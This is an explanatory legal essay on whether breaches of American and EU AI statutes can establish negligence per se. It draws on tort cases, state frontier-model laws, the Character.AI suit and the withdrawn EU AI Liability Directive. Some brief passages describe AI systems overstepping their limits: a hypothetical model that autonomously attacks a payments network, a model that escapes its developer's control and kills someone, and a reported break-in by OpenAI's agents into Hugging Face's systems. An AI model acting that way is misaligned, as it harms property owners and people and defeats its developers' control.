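# Should breaking an AI statute count as negligence per se?

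## How breaking a statute can settle part of a lawsuit

Negligence per se is a rule of American tort law, the body of law under which injured people claim damages. Under this rule, an unexcused breach of a safety statute establishes that the defendant failed to take the care that negligence law requires. Judges developed the rule in cases about matters such as carriage lamps and building codes. It now matters for artificial intelligence because Colorado, California, New York and the European Union have passed laws on how companies must assess, document and control AI systems, and those laws leave most of the enforcement to public authorities. If a company breaches such a law and its AI system hurts someone, a court hearing that person's claim might accept the breach as proof of carelessness, let a jury weigh it with the other evidence, or leave it to the regulator to punish.

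The answer can vary by state because tort law is largely state law, and judges built most of it case by case, but the basic structure is much the same everywhere. The Congressional Research Service's *Introduction to Tort Law* (2023) lists four things a plaintiff in a negligence case must ordinarily prove: the defendant owed her a duty, he breached it, she suffered an injury that the law recognises, and the breach caused the injury. A motorist who looks at his phone and hits a pedestrian owed her reasonable care and breached that duty by not watching the road. The jury normally decides whether such conduct was careless. Where negligence per se applies, breaking a statute, such as a ban on holding a phone while driving, settles that question without the jury. The pedestrian must still prove that she was injured and that the motorist's phone use contributed to her injuries.

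### Two filters and five excuses

The American Law Institute is a private body of judges, scholars and practitioners whose summaries of the common law strongly influence courts. Section 14 of its *Restatement (Third) of Torts* (2010) states the rule, which applies only if the statute was designed to prevent the type of accident that the defendant's conduct caused and the victim belongs to the class of people the statute was designed to protect.

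The best-known case is *Martin v. Herzog* (1920), from the New York Court of Appeals. One night in August 1915, William Martin and his wife were driving a buggy without the lights that the state's Highway Law required. Samuel Herzog's car struck them, killing Martin. When his widow sued, Herzog argued that Martin had himself been negligent, which at that time would have defeated her claim. The trial judge told the jurors that they were free to decide whether to treat the missing lights as evidence of fault, and they found Martin blameless. Judge Benjamin Cardozo held that this instruction was wrong. Lights were required to protect other travellers, including Herzog, so omitting them without excuse was "negligence in itself". Jurors had no "dispensing power" to relax the duty.

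Cardozo treated causation as a separate question. Missing lights matter only if they contributed to the collision, and a road can be so bright that a lamp on a buggy would add nothing. He thought that a crash with an unseen buggy more than an hour after sundown was enough to infer that the missing lights had contributed, unless the offender produced evidence against it. Mrs Martin said she had produced such evidence, citing moonlight, an electric lamp and the glare of the car itself. Judge Hogan, in dissent, stressed testimony that Herzog was on the wrong side of the road and that his headlights lit its full width. If the jury believed that testimony, the missing lights had little to do with the death.

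The English case *Gorris v. Scott* (1874) is the usual illustration of the type-of-accident filter. A shipowner hired to carry sheep ignored an order, made under the Contagious Diseases (Animals) Act 1869, to keep them in pens, and a storm washed the sheep overboard. Pens might well have saved them, but their owner lost the lawsuit because the Act was meant to prevent infection, and drowning is a different kind of accident. According to the judgment published by ICLR, the English law-reporting council, Parliament passed the Act "merely for sanitary purposes".

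A statute can also fail to cover the victim. In *McCarthy v. Weathervane Seafoods* (2011), a New Hampshire case reprinted in CALI's *Negligence Per Se and Res Ipsa Loquitur*, a repairman fell from a restaurant's ladder and sued, relying on a state labour rule about ladders. The federal court eventually held that the rule did not cover independent contractors working for private firms. That left him with an ordinary negligence claim about grease on the pavement.

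Some courts also require the statute to be specific. In *Heath v. La Mariana Apartments* (2008), the New Mexico Supreme Court considered the case of a three-year-old who fell through a gap of eight and three-quarter inches beside a balcony rail. The building code in force when the apartments were built allowed nine inches. Later editions cut the limit to six and then four because children were falling through or getting stuck, but the only provisions that might have required the owner to refit an old balcony referred generally to conditions "dangerous to life". The court refused to base negligence per se on that phrase. To apply it, a jury would have to ask what a reasonable owner would have done, as it does in any negligence case, so the phrase supplied no separate standard. A jury could apply a four-inch limit without asking that question. The same objection would apply to an AI statute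 that only required developers to use reasonable care.

Even a breach that passes every test may have an excuse, and section 15 of the Restatement lists five:

- The violation was reasonable in light of the actor's childhood, physical disability or physical incapacity.
- The actor took reasonable care in trying to comply.
- The actor neither knew nor should have known the facts that brought the statute into play.
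- The authorities presented the statute's requirements to the public in a confusing way.
- Obeying would have carried a greater risk of physical harm than disobeying.

A company can't plead childhood, but it could try most of the other excuses. The excuse for a careful attempt to comply probably applies most widely. It covers a firm that ran a sound compliance programme and missed something anyway, so it keeps negligence per se from becoming strict liability, meaning liability without proof of carelessness.

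### What a breach proves

Under the Restatement and in most states, a jury that finds an unexcused breach must find negligence. Evidence that the defendant was otherwise a careful operator is then irrelevant to that issue.

In California, the rule is a rebuttable presumption, so the court takes carelessness as proved unless the defendant disproves it. *Evidence Code section 669* applies the presumption when someone violates a statute, ordinance or regulation, the violation causes death or injury to person or property, and the law was meant to prevent that kind of accident and protect that kind of victim. The defendant can rebut it by proving that he did what a person of ordinary prudence who wanted to comply would have done. According to the notes to the Judicial Council of California's model jury instruction, *CACI No. 418. Presumption of Negligence per se* (2025), the jury normally decides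 whether the defendant broke the law and whether the breach caused the harm, while the judge decides whether the statute fits the accident and the victim. If the jury finds no violation, the plaintiff can still win by proving carelessness in the ordinary way.

California's rule and the Restatement's differ less than their labels suggest. Both excuse a violation if the party carefully tried to comply, and California's jurors, too, must find negligence if they find that an unexcused violation caused the harm. California's code explicitly requires the party who broke the law to prove the excuse.

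A breach that is only evidence of negligence has a much weaker effect, because the jury may still conclude that the defendant took enough care. In New York, the effect of a breach depends largely on who made the rule. In *Yenem Corp. v 281 Broadway Holdings* (2012), the state's Court of Appeals repeated its settled position that breach of a state statute imposing a specific duty is negligence per se, while breach of a municipal ordinance is only evidence of negligence. In *Cruz v City of New York*, an intermediate court gave New York City's rules the same weaker effect as the city's code. Cardozo acknowledged in 1920 that the distinction had critics, because an ordinance is law within its own territory.

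In *Yenem*, the court went further than negligence per se and imposed absolute liability, so the excavator's precautions were no defence. An excavation 18 feet deep had left the building next door, a Manhattan landmark, leaning by about nine inches. The duty to protect neighbouring structures was then in the city's code, but it came from an 1855 state law meant to move the risk from the neighbour to the excavator.

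New Jersey usually treats a violation as evidence of negligence, with some exceptions. New Jersey Courts' *Charge 5.10I*, another model jury instruction, cites *Eaton v. Eaton* (1990) as a case of negligence per se because the traffic statute there incorporated the common-law standard of care. The New Mexico decision rejects negligence per se for the same reason. The practical difference is small, because the jury has to decide whether the defendant was careless before it can find a violation of this kind of statute.

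### Suing under a statute and borrowing from it

Three questions about a statute are easy to confuse: whether the legislature gave injured people a right to sue over a violation (a private right of action), whether a court may borrow the statute's standard in a negligence claim that exists independently of the statute, and who may collect the statute's penalties. An attorney general or a regulator usually collects the penalties, and a clause giving them that power does not necessarily address damages for a victim.

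*Stachowski v. Estate of Radman*, in which a tenant said she had fallen through a rotten handrail, depended on the difference between two kinds of private claim. According to the Indiana Office of Court Services' 2018 summary of the case, a plaintiff may claim negligence per se, arguing that breaking a statute or ordinance proves breach of a duty of care that the common law already imposed. Or she may argue that the enactment itself created an enforceable duty, in which case she needs a private right of action.

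Borrowing a statute's standard therefore requires an existing duty. In *Denson v. National Casualty Company* (2023), a man had died in a crash allegedly caused by a drunk driver whom a bar had allegedly overserved. The bar's state-required liquor liability insurance had lapsed, and its insurer had broken a statute by failing to report the lapse to the revenue department. The man's estate sued the insurer. The South Carolina Supreme Court held that the insurer owed him no common-law duty and that the legislature had created no right to sue, so there was no claim in which to use the statute. It also found that the reporting rule was not meant to prevent this type of harm. Quoting the federal judge Richard Posner, the court warned that otherwise every statute containing a standard of care would carry an implied right to sue. California's opinions are looser about requiring an existing duty.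 One quoted by the Judicial Council of California describes plaintiffs as borrowing statutes to prove both the duty and the standard of care.

AI cases are likely to fall on both sides of this line. A pedestrian hit by a self-driving car already has an ordinary negligence claim. Someone harmed by a stranger who had help from a chatbot may first have to persuade a court that the developer owed her a duty.

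Where the duty does exist, a court may still borrow the statute's standard of care even if the statute creates no private right of action. Whether a private right exists depends on what the legislature intended, but courts set the standard of care in negligence themselves. California's Supreme Court held in *Ramirez v. Plough* (1993) that a legislative standard governs civil liability "only because the court accepts it". Geistfeld (2014) explains borrowing as deference, in which judges follow the policy decision behind a safety statute out of respect for it, although the statute does not require them to.

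Courts have split on whether a statute that creates no individual right to sue can still support negligence per se. South Carolina allowed it in *Whitlaw v. Kroger Co.* (1991), where, as the South Carolina Supreme Court later described it, two statutes gave rise to liability only as a means of establishing negligence per se. The Kansas Supreme Court refused it in *Pullen v West* (2004), in which a guest at a Fourth of July party had lost the sight of one eye to a commercial-grade firework. His hosts owed him a duty under ordinary negligence law, but the court rejected negligence per se because the state's fire-prevention law and the fireworks code protected the general public and the legislature had not intended an individual right to sue. It sent the case back because the trial judge should have told the jury about the code's requirements as industry standards. Without that guidance, the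 first jury had put 92% of the fault on the guest. Under the Kansas approach, then, a jury may still consider a safety rule when deciding whether someone acted carefully, even if breaking the rule does not settle breach.

The Kansas side has a serious argument. A legislature that sets fines and names an enforcer has chosen its remedy, and a court that lets plaintiffs use the statute adds one that the legislature left out. Bexis, who blogs about drug and device litigation from the defence side, cites a 1989 New York judgment for the principle that legislatures may choose how to enforce their goals as well as the goals themselves. The federal appeals court for the Eighth Circuit reasoned similarly in *Alleruzzo v. SuperValu, Inc* (2019), a suit over a data breach at a retailer. According to the law firm Fenwick's *Eighth Circuit Finds No Duty for Retailers to Safeguard Personal Data*, the plaintiff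 tried to base his negligence claim on the Federal Trade Commission Act, and the court said that Congress had let only the Commission enforce the Act.

That decision helps defendants less than its language suggests. The court had already found that Illinois law put no duty on merchants to protect customers' data, so the plaintiff needed the federal statute to create his claim, as the estate did in *Denson*. A plaintiff who already has a negligence claim asks the court for much less. The defendant can still make the argument about chosen remedies against her, but must show that the legislature meant to restrict what courts may consider when deciding what counts as careful.

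Legislatures can decide whether courts may use a rule to set the standard of care. California's did so for workplace-safety rules when it amended its labour code in 1999, and the state's courts have since treated those rules like any other statute that may set the standard.

### Obeying the statute

Although breaking a statute can establish negligence, obeying one does not by itself rule it out. Under section 16 of the Restatement, compliance is evidence of care, but a jury may still find that a reasonable person would have taken further precautions. The US Supreme Court took this view in the late nineteenth century in *Grand Trunk Railway v. Ives*, and the usual justification is that safety statutes set a minimum. In the New Mexico balcony case, the gap met the code the building was built under, but the ordinary negligence claim still went to the jury, which cleared the owner. The one firm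 protection section 16 gives defendants is that they are not negligent for leaving out a precaution that a statute forbids.

The traditional rule is similar when a plaintiff alleges that a product has a defective design. Wittlin's *Evidence of Compliance* describes proof of compliance in these cases as generally admissible but never decisive. It notes that the Pennsylvania Supreme Court departed from this rule in late 2023 and held such evidence inadmissible in products liability cases, which puts the state in a small minority. A legislature can instead enact a safe harbour, which shields a defendant that met a stated standard. Without one, a developer that has obeyed every AI statute may still have to defend the rest of its conduct before a jury.

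## What American AI statutes say about private lawsuits

Whether a plaintiff can use an AI statute in a negligence case depends partly on what its drafters wrote about private lawsuits. The main American examples come from Colorado, California and New York. Colorado passed an act in 2024 and a replacement in 2026, both covering AI used in decisions about jobs, loans, housing and similar matters. California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act cover frontier models, which both define as general-purpose models trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations.

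Federal officials have been trying to override state AI laws since December 2025, but Congress has passed no general statute that does so. Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026) describes objections to the effort. A House draft covered in Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) would suspend the state laws for three years. Smith (2026), in *What the Blue Wave Means for AI Policy*, expects the midterm elections to leave the patchwork of state laws in place but make a federal standard possible.

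None of the four state acts gives a member of the public a right to sue over an injury from a violation, but their wording differs:

| Act | Private right of action | Claims under other law |
|---|---|---|
| Colorado, 2024 | The act is no basis for one, under the act "or any other law" | Unaffected |
| Colorado, 2026 | The act creates no "new" one | Existing remedies remain, including product liability |
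| California, SB 53 | No clause on the subject | Existing rights and remedies remain |
| New York, RAISE Act | The act creates none "associated with" violations | Existing rights and remedies remain |

### Colorado's duty of care and its replacement

Colorado's first act (Colo. Rev. Stat. § 6-1-1701 et seq. (2024)) required developers of high-risk AI systems to use reasonable care to protect consumers from algorithmic discrimination. Businesses that used the systems, which the act calls deployers, had the same duty and also had to run a risk-management programme and complete impact assessments. Only the attorney general could enforce the act. Courts would presume that a company had used reasonable care if it had met the act's detailed requirements, but only in cases brought by the attorney general.

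Section 6-1-1706 of the act contained two clauses that are hard to reconcile. Subsection (5) preserved every "right, claim, remedy, presumption, or defense" available under other law. Subsection (6) barred using the act as the basis for a private right of action for violations of the act "or any other law". A defendant could argue that a negligence claim that relies on a breach of the act is based on the act. The plaintiff could answer that her claim comes from the common law, that the act only supplies the standard, and that subsection (5) preserved presumptions, which would cover negligence per se in the form California gives it. Her reading still gives "any other law" an effect, because the phrase would stop consumers from suing over a breach under the state's general consumer-protection statute. The text supports either side, so the 2024 act did not clearly bar courts from borrowing its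 standard.

A plaintiff would have gained little from borrowing the general duty anyway. Like the vague phrase in the New Mexico balcony case, it set no standard separate from ordinary negligence. The duty to complete an impact assessment was more specific, so it would have been a better candidate for negligence per se.

The legislature postponed the start of the 2024 act's duties from February 2026 to the end of June. xAI, which develops the Grok models, sued to block the act. On 14 May, before the duties began, the governor signed a replacement that the Senate had passed by 34 votes to 1, according to the Colorado General Assembly's *Automated Decision-Making Technology* (2026).

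The replacement, the Colorado General Assembly's *Senate Bill 26-189* (2026), applies to decisions made from 1 January 2027 and has no general duty of care. Developers must tell deployers about a system's intended uses, its known limitations and when not to use it. Deployers must notify consumers that a system will influence a decision and explain an adverse outcome within 30 days. On request, they must also explain how to correct wrong data and, where commercially reasonable, offer human review.

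A plaintiff can argue that negligence per se survives under the new act, because an ordinary negligence claim is not a "new" right of action and the legislature dropped the words "or any other law". The clause that gives the attorney general exclusive enforcement applies "without regard to any other provision in this title 6". Title 6 is Colorado's consumer and commercial code, and a negligence claim arises outside it.

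A defendant would answer that awarding damages for a missing notice amounts to private enforcement of the act. The act lets companies correct violations before the attorney general sues, but a private plaintiff could sue without giving them that chance. The defendant would read existing remedies as those people had before the act, when nobody could recover damages for the lack of an AI notice. The Kansas court's reasoning in the fireworks case was similar. The plaintiff's reading fits the text better, partly because correcting a violation does nothing for someone it has already hurt, but a court that reasons as the Kansas court did could still reject the claim.

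The question may seldom arise in practice. Most of the act's requirements don't apply to many health-care providers, to insurers already subject to the state's rules on algorithms, or to medical devices under federal oversight, so they don't cover many of the decisions most likely to cause physical injury. If an employer rejected a job applicant and refused her a human review, she would have to prove that a reviewer would have reversed the decision. Her loss would also be purely financial, which negligence law often doesn't compensate.

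A plaintiff with evidence of discrimination would do better to sue under Colorado's anti-discrimination laws. The new act confirms that developers and deployers can both be liable in such cases and requires the court to divide fault between them. It also voids contract terms that would make one company pay for the other's discrimination. Complying with the act is not a defence to a breach of any other law.

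Public enforcement starts with few resources. For the 2026–27 financial year the legislature gave the state's law department $46,190, assuming the work would need 0.4 of a full-time post. That figure understates the department's capacity, because the act will be in force for only half of that year and the department has other consumer-protection staff. Until 2030 the attorney general must also give a company 60 days to correct a violation before suing, if she thinks it can be corrected. She can skip this step for knowing or repeated violations.

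### The frontier laws in California and New York

SB 53, reproduced in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), applies most of its requirements to large frontier developers, those with annual revenues above $500 million. Each must write, publish and follow a frontier AI framework describing how it manages catastrophic risk. Frontier developers of any size must report serious safety incidents to the state, normally within 15 days. A large developer that fails to report, publishes a misleading statement about its compliance or breaks its framework faces a penalty of up to $1 million per violation.

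Section 22757.15 allows only the attorney general to sue for the penalty. It does not address damages, and section 5 of the bill preserves rights and remedies under existing law. The bill also lets employees sue developers that retaliate against them for reporting dangers, and lets courts award them legal fees. Because legislators gave employees a right to sue but did not give one to injured people, they probably did not intend injured people to sue under the act.

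SB 53 has no clause to stop courts from borrowing its requirements as the standard of care in negligence suits. California's privacy statute tries to prevent such borrowing in Civil Code section 1798.150(c), which forbids reading that statute as "the basis for a private right of action under any other law". California's presumption of negligence applies to violations of statutes generally, so an injured person could invoke it if SB 53 fits her accident. The law firm Latham & Watkins, in *California Assumes Role as Lead US Regulator of AI*, says that SB 53 "does not impose downstream liability" on developers, unlike SB 1047, the bill that Governor Newsom vetoed in 2024. That describes the act's own requirements and does not mean that developers are immune from tort claims, which SB 53 leaves alone.

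New York's clauses are more explicit. Under section 1427 of the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act*, nothing in the act creates a private right of action "associated with violations". This clause only prevents courts from finding a new right in the act, and section 1424 keeps existing remedies, although a defendant could argue that negligence per se is associated with a violation. Section 1427 also lets a large developer argue that someone else was responsible for "any alleged harm, injury or damage" from a catastrophic risk. That provision would have little purpose unless the drafters expected people to sue for damages. New York treats breach of a state statute that imposes a specific duty as negligence per se, so a plaintiff there would have a reasonable starting point.

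New York amended the RAISE Act in March 2026, and the act now takes effect on 1 January 2027. According to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California*, the amendment cut the maximum penalties by 90%, to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for each later one. It also replaced the act's definition of a large developer with California's revenue threshold. New York still requires faster incident reports than California, within 72 hours.

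Both legislatures wanted more transparency, and both found, in nearly the same words, that collective safety would also depend partly on developers "taking due care" in proportion to the foreseeable risks. A plaintiff can cite this finding as evidence that legislators expected developers to owe a duty of care, but it supports an ordinary negligence claim more than negligence per se. The acts require transparency and impose no general duty of care. California's finding makes the contrast sharper because it joins transparency and due care with "but", where New York's uses "and". If the acts exist to inform the public and the authorities, a defendant can argue that they were never meant to set the standard of care.

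### One broken framework and two injuries

Suppose a large developer promises in its framework not to release a model until outside experts have tested whether it can carry out cyberattacks by itself and the developer has dealt with whatever they find. If it then releases a model without the test, it violates both frontier laws.

In the first version of the example, the model attacks a payments network without meaningful human oversight and destroys more than $1 billion of property. Under both laws, catastrophic risk covers a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion of property damage, in a single incident of a listed kind. Cyberattacks without meaningful human oversight are on the list. The accident is therefore the type the framework duty was designed to prevent, and the owners of the damaged property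 have a good claim to be among the people it protects. A court following Kansas might object that the law protects the public in general.

Small changes to the facts would weaken the case. If a criminal had directed the attack throughout, it would not count as an attack without human oversight. Investors' losses from a fall in share price would not count towards the $1 billion, because both laws exclude lost equity value.

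In the second version, the same model gives a user bad medical advice and he becomes seriously ill. The developer has broken the same promise, but the promise concerned cyberattacks and the statute concerns catastrophes. The statute was not designed to prevent an illness like his, just as the law in the sheep case was not designed to prevent drowning. He can still bring an ordinary negligence claim about how the developer tested the model's medical answers.

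Some injuries fall between these two. An autonomous attack that did $200 million of damage might still qualify, because the definition concerns the size of the risk the developer had to manage. The victim could argue that her loss came from that risk. The laws also define a "critical safety incident" to include loss of control of a model that causes death or bodily injury, with no minimum number of victims, and a framework must cover how the developer identifies and responds to such incidents. The family of one person killed by a model that had escaped its developer's control would therefore have a better argument than the user who received bad medical advice.

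Even the owners of the payments network would have to prove causation by showing that the test would have revealed the danger, that the developer would then have delayed or changed the model, and that the change would have prevented this attack. In *Martin v. Herzog*, the jury only had to consider whether a lamp would have let a driver see a buggy.

Other violations are even harder to connect to an injury. If a developer fails to publish a report, a plaintiff must show who would have read it and what they would have done. Reporting an incident late can't have caused that incident, but it might have contributed to a later one. A broken promise to keep a particular safeguard running is much more useful to a plaintiff, because she can ask directly whether that safeguard would have stopped the harm.

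### Companies that write their own standard

Using a framework in this way raises a fairness problem, because the defendant wrote the standard. SB 53 lists ten topics that a framework must cover, including risk thresholds, safeguards and cybersecurity, but the developer mostly decides what to promise about them. A company that promises outside testing and skips it has broken the law, while a competitor that never promised it may have complied, even though its model is no safer. If a broken promise established negligence, lawyers would have a strong reason to remove firm promises from the framework's next version.

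Courts borrow a statute's standard largely out of respect for the legislature's decision about safety, but here the legislature did not decide how much testing is enough. New York courts give city ordinances less weight than state statutes because of who made them, so they might hesitate to give a company's own document more weight than an ordinance.

The reply is that the legislature did require something specific of large developers, which is to comply with the frameworks they publish. Developers know more than legislators about their models, and the technology changes quickly, so it is reasonable to have developers write the details. They can't quietly abandon a promise, because they must publish any material change and their reasons within 30 days. A weak framework also doesn't protect a company from an ordinary negligence claim, in which the plaintiff could compare it with what other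 developers promise.

This reply justifies the state's penalties and is a good reason to show the broken promise to a jury. It is a weaker reason to treat the breach as conclusive, because companies would still benefit from promising less. If the breach is only evidence of negligence, a jury can consider why the company made the promise, why it broke it and whether a careful developer would have done the same.

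### Statutes that allow private suits

Legislatures can directly give people injured by violations of an AI law the right to sue. California did so in SB 243 (2025), which regulates companion chatbots, meaning systems designed to meet a user's social needs. Among other duties, operators must maintain a protocol to prevent their chatbots from producing content about suicide or self-harm. A person injured by a violation can sue for an injunction, legal fees and the greater of her actual losses or $1,000 per violation.

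She does not need negligence per se for that claim. She must still connect the violation to her injury, but a protocol against self-harm content relates far more directly to a user's suicide than a framework for catastrophic risk does. SB 243 preserves duties and remedies under other laws, so she could also plead negligence.

### Negligence per se in the Character.AI case

The leading AI case on negligence per se involved a chatbot and an older criminal law. Sewell Setzer III, a 14-year-old in Florida, died by suicide in February 2024 after months of conversations with characters on Character.AI, an app whose chatbots imitate fictional and real people. His mother, Megan Garcia, sued its developer, Character Technologies, along with its founders and Google. Her claims included product liability, ordinary negligence and negligence per se.

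Garcia based her negligence per se claim on a Florida statute against the online sexual exploitation of children. It prohibits intentionally simulating sexual activity live over the internet when the person doing so knows, or should know, that a child under 16 is watching. She cited sexual and romantic exchanges between her son and the characters. The defendants argued that these did not amount to simulated sexual activity.

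In *Garcia v. Character Technologies, Inc.* (2025), the US District Court for the Middle District of Florida refused to dismiss the claim. The judge explained briefly that it could continue because both sides had offered only conclusory statements about whether the chats met the statute's definition. At that stage she had to assume that Garcia's factual allegations were true. She did not examine whether the statute was designed to prevent suicide, or whether a company "intentionally" simulates sexual activity when its model generates the words. The ruling shows that such a claim can survive an early challenge, but it gives little guidance on whether the claim would ultimately succeed.

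The court's decision on ordinary negligence may matter more to later plaintiffs. It held that Garcia had adequately alleged a duty of care, because the defendants had released an app that created a foreseeable risk they could control. Unlike the estate in *Denson*, a plaintiff who establishes that duty has a claim in which a court could borrow a statute's standard.

AEI's *Suicides, Settlements, and Unresolved Chatbot Issues* notes two other obstacles: causation is difficult to prove because many factors influence a suicide, and First Amendment protection for chatbot output would probably defeat most tort claims. The judge said only that she was not yet prepared to treat the output as speech. Character Technologies and Google agreed to settle with Garcia in January 2026, before a jury could decide whether the chats broke the Florida statute or contributed to her son's death.

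## How European law treats a breach of the AI Act in a damages claim

Someone harmed by a breach of the EU's AI Act (Regulation (EU) 2024/1689) cannot claim damages under the Act itself. The Act's most detailed duties concern high-risk systems, such as CV-sorting software and AI used in robot-assisted surgery (European Commission, *AI Act*). Regulators can fine a large company that breaches these duties up to €15 million or 3% of its worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. Anyone who suspects a breach can complain to the national authority under Article 85.

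The Act also amends Directive 2020/1828, which lets approved organisations bring collective actions for consumers. These organisations can ask a court to stop a breach, but they can obtain compensation only if EU or national law already gives the consumers a right to it. The AI Act creates no such right, unlike the GDPR, the EU's data-protection law, whose Article 82 lets anyone who suffers damage from a breach claim compensation from the organisation responsible.

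An injured person must therefore rely on other law. She can sue over a defective product, under rules that the EU has largely harmonised, or for fault under national law. In 2022 the Commission proposed a directive that would have made fault claims involving AI easier to prove.

### The AI Liability Directive and its withdrawal

The European Commission's proposal, COM(2022) 496, kept each country's definitions of fault and damage and focused on evidence. The Commission argued that AI systems can be so opaque that a victim may not be able to show how a company's mistake produced a particular output.

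Suppose a hospital uses AI software to read scans, and the software misses a patient's tumour because its provider, the company that developed it, trained it on poor data. Under Article 3 of the proposal, the patient could have asked a court to make the provider disclose evidence about the system, if she first produced enough facts to make her claim plausible. The court would have limited the order to what was necessary and proportionate. If the provider had disobeyed, the court would have presumed that the provider had breached its duty of care unless it proved otherwise.

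Article 4 split causation into two links, one from the provider's fault to the system's output and one from the output to the injury. The patient had to prove the fault, unless the court had already presumed it, and she had to prove that the missed tumour harmed her. If the fault was reasonably likely to have influenced the output, the court would presume that it had. When the defendant was the provider of a high-risk system, only certain breaches of the AI Act counted:

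- It had developed the system with data that fell short of the Act's quality criteria.
- The system did not meet the Act's transparency requirements.
- People could not oversee the system effectively.
- The system was not accurate, robust or secure enough.
- The provider had failed to correct, withdraw or recall a non-compliant system immediately.

Failure to register the system was not on the list. The duty also had to be directly intended to protect against the damage that occurred, which is close to the test under which the sheep owner lost in *Gorris v. Scott*.

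The provider could rebut the presumption by showing, for example, that the software would have missed this tumour even with good training data. It could also avoid the presumption by showing that the patient had reasonable access to enough evidence and expertise to prove the link herself. For systems that were not high-risk, the presumption applied only if the court found the link excessively difficult to prove.

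Under negligence per se, violating the statute establishes breach, but the claimant must still prove causation. The proposal generally required the claimant to prove fault, then made part of causation easier to prove. That may be more useful in AI cases, because a breach such as the skipped cyberattack test is often easier to prove than its effect.

The Commission announced in February 2025 that it would drop its proposed AI Liability Directive, and formally withdrew it on 6 October. Digital Policy Alert's *European Commission officially withdrew proposal for a Directive* reports that the Commission did so because it thought governments were unlikely to agree. Henna Virkkunen, the Commission's executive vice-president for tech sovereignty, also said the directive would have led to fragmented rules across the member states, according to IPWatchdog's *EU Commission Confirms that SEP Regulation,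 AI Liability Directive are Officially Scrapped* (2025).

Axel Voss, the German conservative who led the European Parliament's work on the proposed AI Liability Directive, thought it would reduce fragmentation. In *Directive on AI liability still a long way from achieving unanimity*, Stieffatre quotes him pointing to "27 different liability laws" that the EU might combine. Virkkunen was right that a directive could not produce uniform results if it left fault and damage to national law. But national laws differed with or without the directive, and its withdrawal meant losing the common rules on evidence that would have narrowed those differences.

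Parliament had also been divided over the proposal. Its internal market committee called the directive premature and unnecessary, according to the European Parliament's *AI liability directive* page. In December 2025 the legal affairs committee voted against suing the Commission over the withdrawal, according to Digital Policy Alert's *European Parliament’s Legal Affairs Committee rejected proposal for legal action*.

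The subject came up again in autumn 2026, after OpenAI's agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. *Is Europe Ready for Advanced AI?* (Jahangir, 2026) cites Risto Uuk of the Future of Life Institute, an AI governance non-profit, as saying that several members of Parliament saw such incidents as evidence of gaps in the law. When Parliament debated AI governance on 22 October, the Socialist Alex Agius Saliba called the withdrawal "a big mistake". *Von der Leyen’s centrist allies clash over AI liability rules* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that the Green member Kim van Sparrentak wanted a liability act that also covered the testing and development of AI. Arba Kokalari, from the centre-right, replied that the AI Act already gave Europe a full rulebook.

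*European Parliament Divided on How to Govern AI At Home and Abroad* (Soares, 2026) reports that Commissioner Jozef Síkela told the same debate that the Commission had supported the directive but had met "big reluctance" from national governments. He added that the AI Act and the revised Product Liability Directive already dealt with some aspects of liability. A few days earlier, Brando Benifei, who helped negotiate the AI Act for Parliament, had objected to relying on the Act because fines can punish a company without compensating its victims. Product liability compensates only some victims.

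### When a breach makes a product defective

The European Union's revised Product Liability Directive, *Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2024), makes manufacturers strictly liable for defective products and explicitly includes software. The claimant must prove the defect, the damage and the causal link between them. Under Article 7, a product is defective if it lacks the safety that a person is entitled to expect or that the law requires.

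Article 10(2)(b) of the 2024 Product Liability Directive is the nearest European counterpart to negligence per se. A court must presume that a product is defective if the claimant shows that it breaks a mandatory safety requirement intended to protect against the risk of the damage she suffered. American courts similarly limit which breaches count, but they use the breach to establish carelessness. Because the directive uses it to establish a defect instead, a manufacturer cannot defend itself by showing that it tried hard to comply. It can still rebut the presumption by proving that the product was safe enough despite the breach.

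The claimant can also obtain the presumption in other ways. Once she has made her claim plausible, she can ask the court to order disclosure under Article 9, and if the defendant withholds relevant evidence, the court must presume a defect. The court must also presume a defect if an obvious malfunction caused the damage during foreseeable use.

The court also presumes causation if the claimant has established a defect and the damage is of a kind typically consistent with it. Under Article 10(4), the court must presume a defect or a causal link if the claimant shows that it is likely but, because the case is complex, still faces excessive difficulties in proving it after disclosure. Product liability helps claimants more with causation than the withdrawn AI Liability Directive would have, because that directive would not have made it easier to prove the link between an AI system's output and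 the injury.

The AI Act's requirements on risk management, human oversight, accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity are the most likely to count as mandatory safety requirements, because they govern how a high-risk system is built and aim partly to protect health and safety. The data-quality rules are also likely to count when poor data lead to a dangerous error, as with the missed tumour. They do not help a claimant when they serve to prevent discrimination, because the directive provides no compensation for it. A duty to register a system is unlikely to count, since an unregistered system is no more dangerous than a registered one. Duties on the hospital that uses the software concern the hospital's conduct, so a breach of them does little to show whether the product was safe.

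General-purpose models are harder to classify. Developers of the most capable ones must assess and reduce systemic risks, which resembles a safety requirement. But a user injured by ordinary bad advice would face the same objection as under California's SB 53, that the duty was meant to prevent much larger dangers.

Obeying the AI Act is not in itself a defence. Under Article 11 of the Product Liability Directive, a manufacturer escapes liability if it proves that complying with a legal requirement caused the defect, which will be rare. It also escapes liability if scientific and technical knowledge did not allow anyone to discover the defect while the product was under its control. Manufacturers can usually argue that a defect arose after the sale, but not if it came from software, an update or a missing safety update within their control.

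The directive's main limit is on who can claim and for what. Only natural persons count as injured persons, and Article 6 limits compensation to death, personal injury (including medically recognised psychological harm), damage to property, and the loss or corruption of data. It excludes property and data used for professional purposes. Recital 24 adds that purely financial loss, invasion of privacy and discrimination do not by themselves trigger liability.

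Hugging Face therefore could not use the directive to recover its own losses from a break-in. Even an individual hurt by a model during testing might have no claim under it, because a manufacturer is not liable if it proves that it had neither placed the product on the market nor put it into service. On these facts, van Sparrentak's complaint about testing identifies a gap, although national fault law might still allow a claim.

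### The gap between the two start dates

The revised directive applies to products placed on the market or put into service after 8 December 2026. An official correction in May 2026 changed the date from 9 December.

Regulation (EU) 2026/1744, known as the AI omnibus, postponed the AI Act's high-risk duties. For uses listed in the Act's Annex III, such as hiring, the duties now start on 2 December 2027 instead of 2 August 2026. For AI in products that other EU safety laws already regulate, such as medical devices, they start on 2 August 2028 instead of 2 August 2027. According to the final text (Council of the EU, 2026), the reasons for the delay were late technical standards and the slow creation of national authorities.

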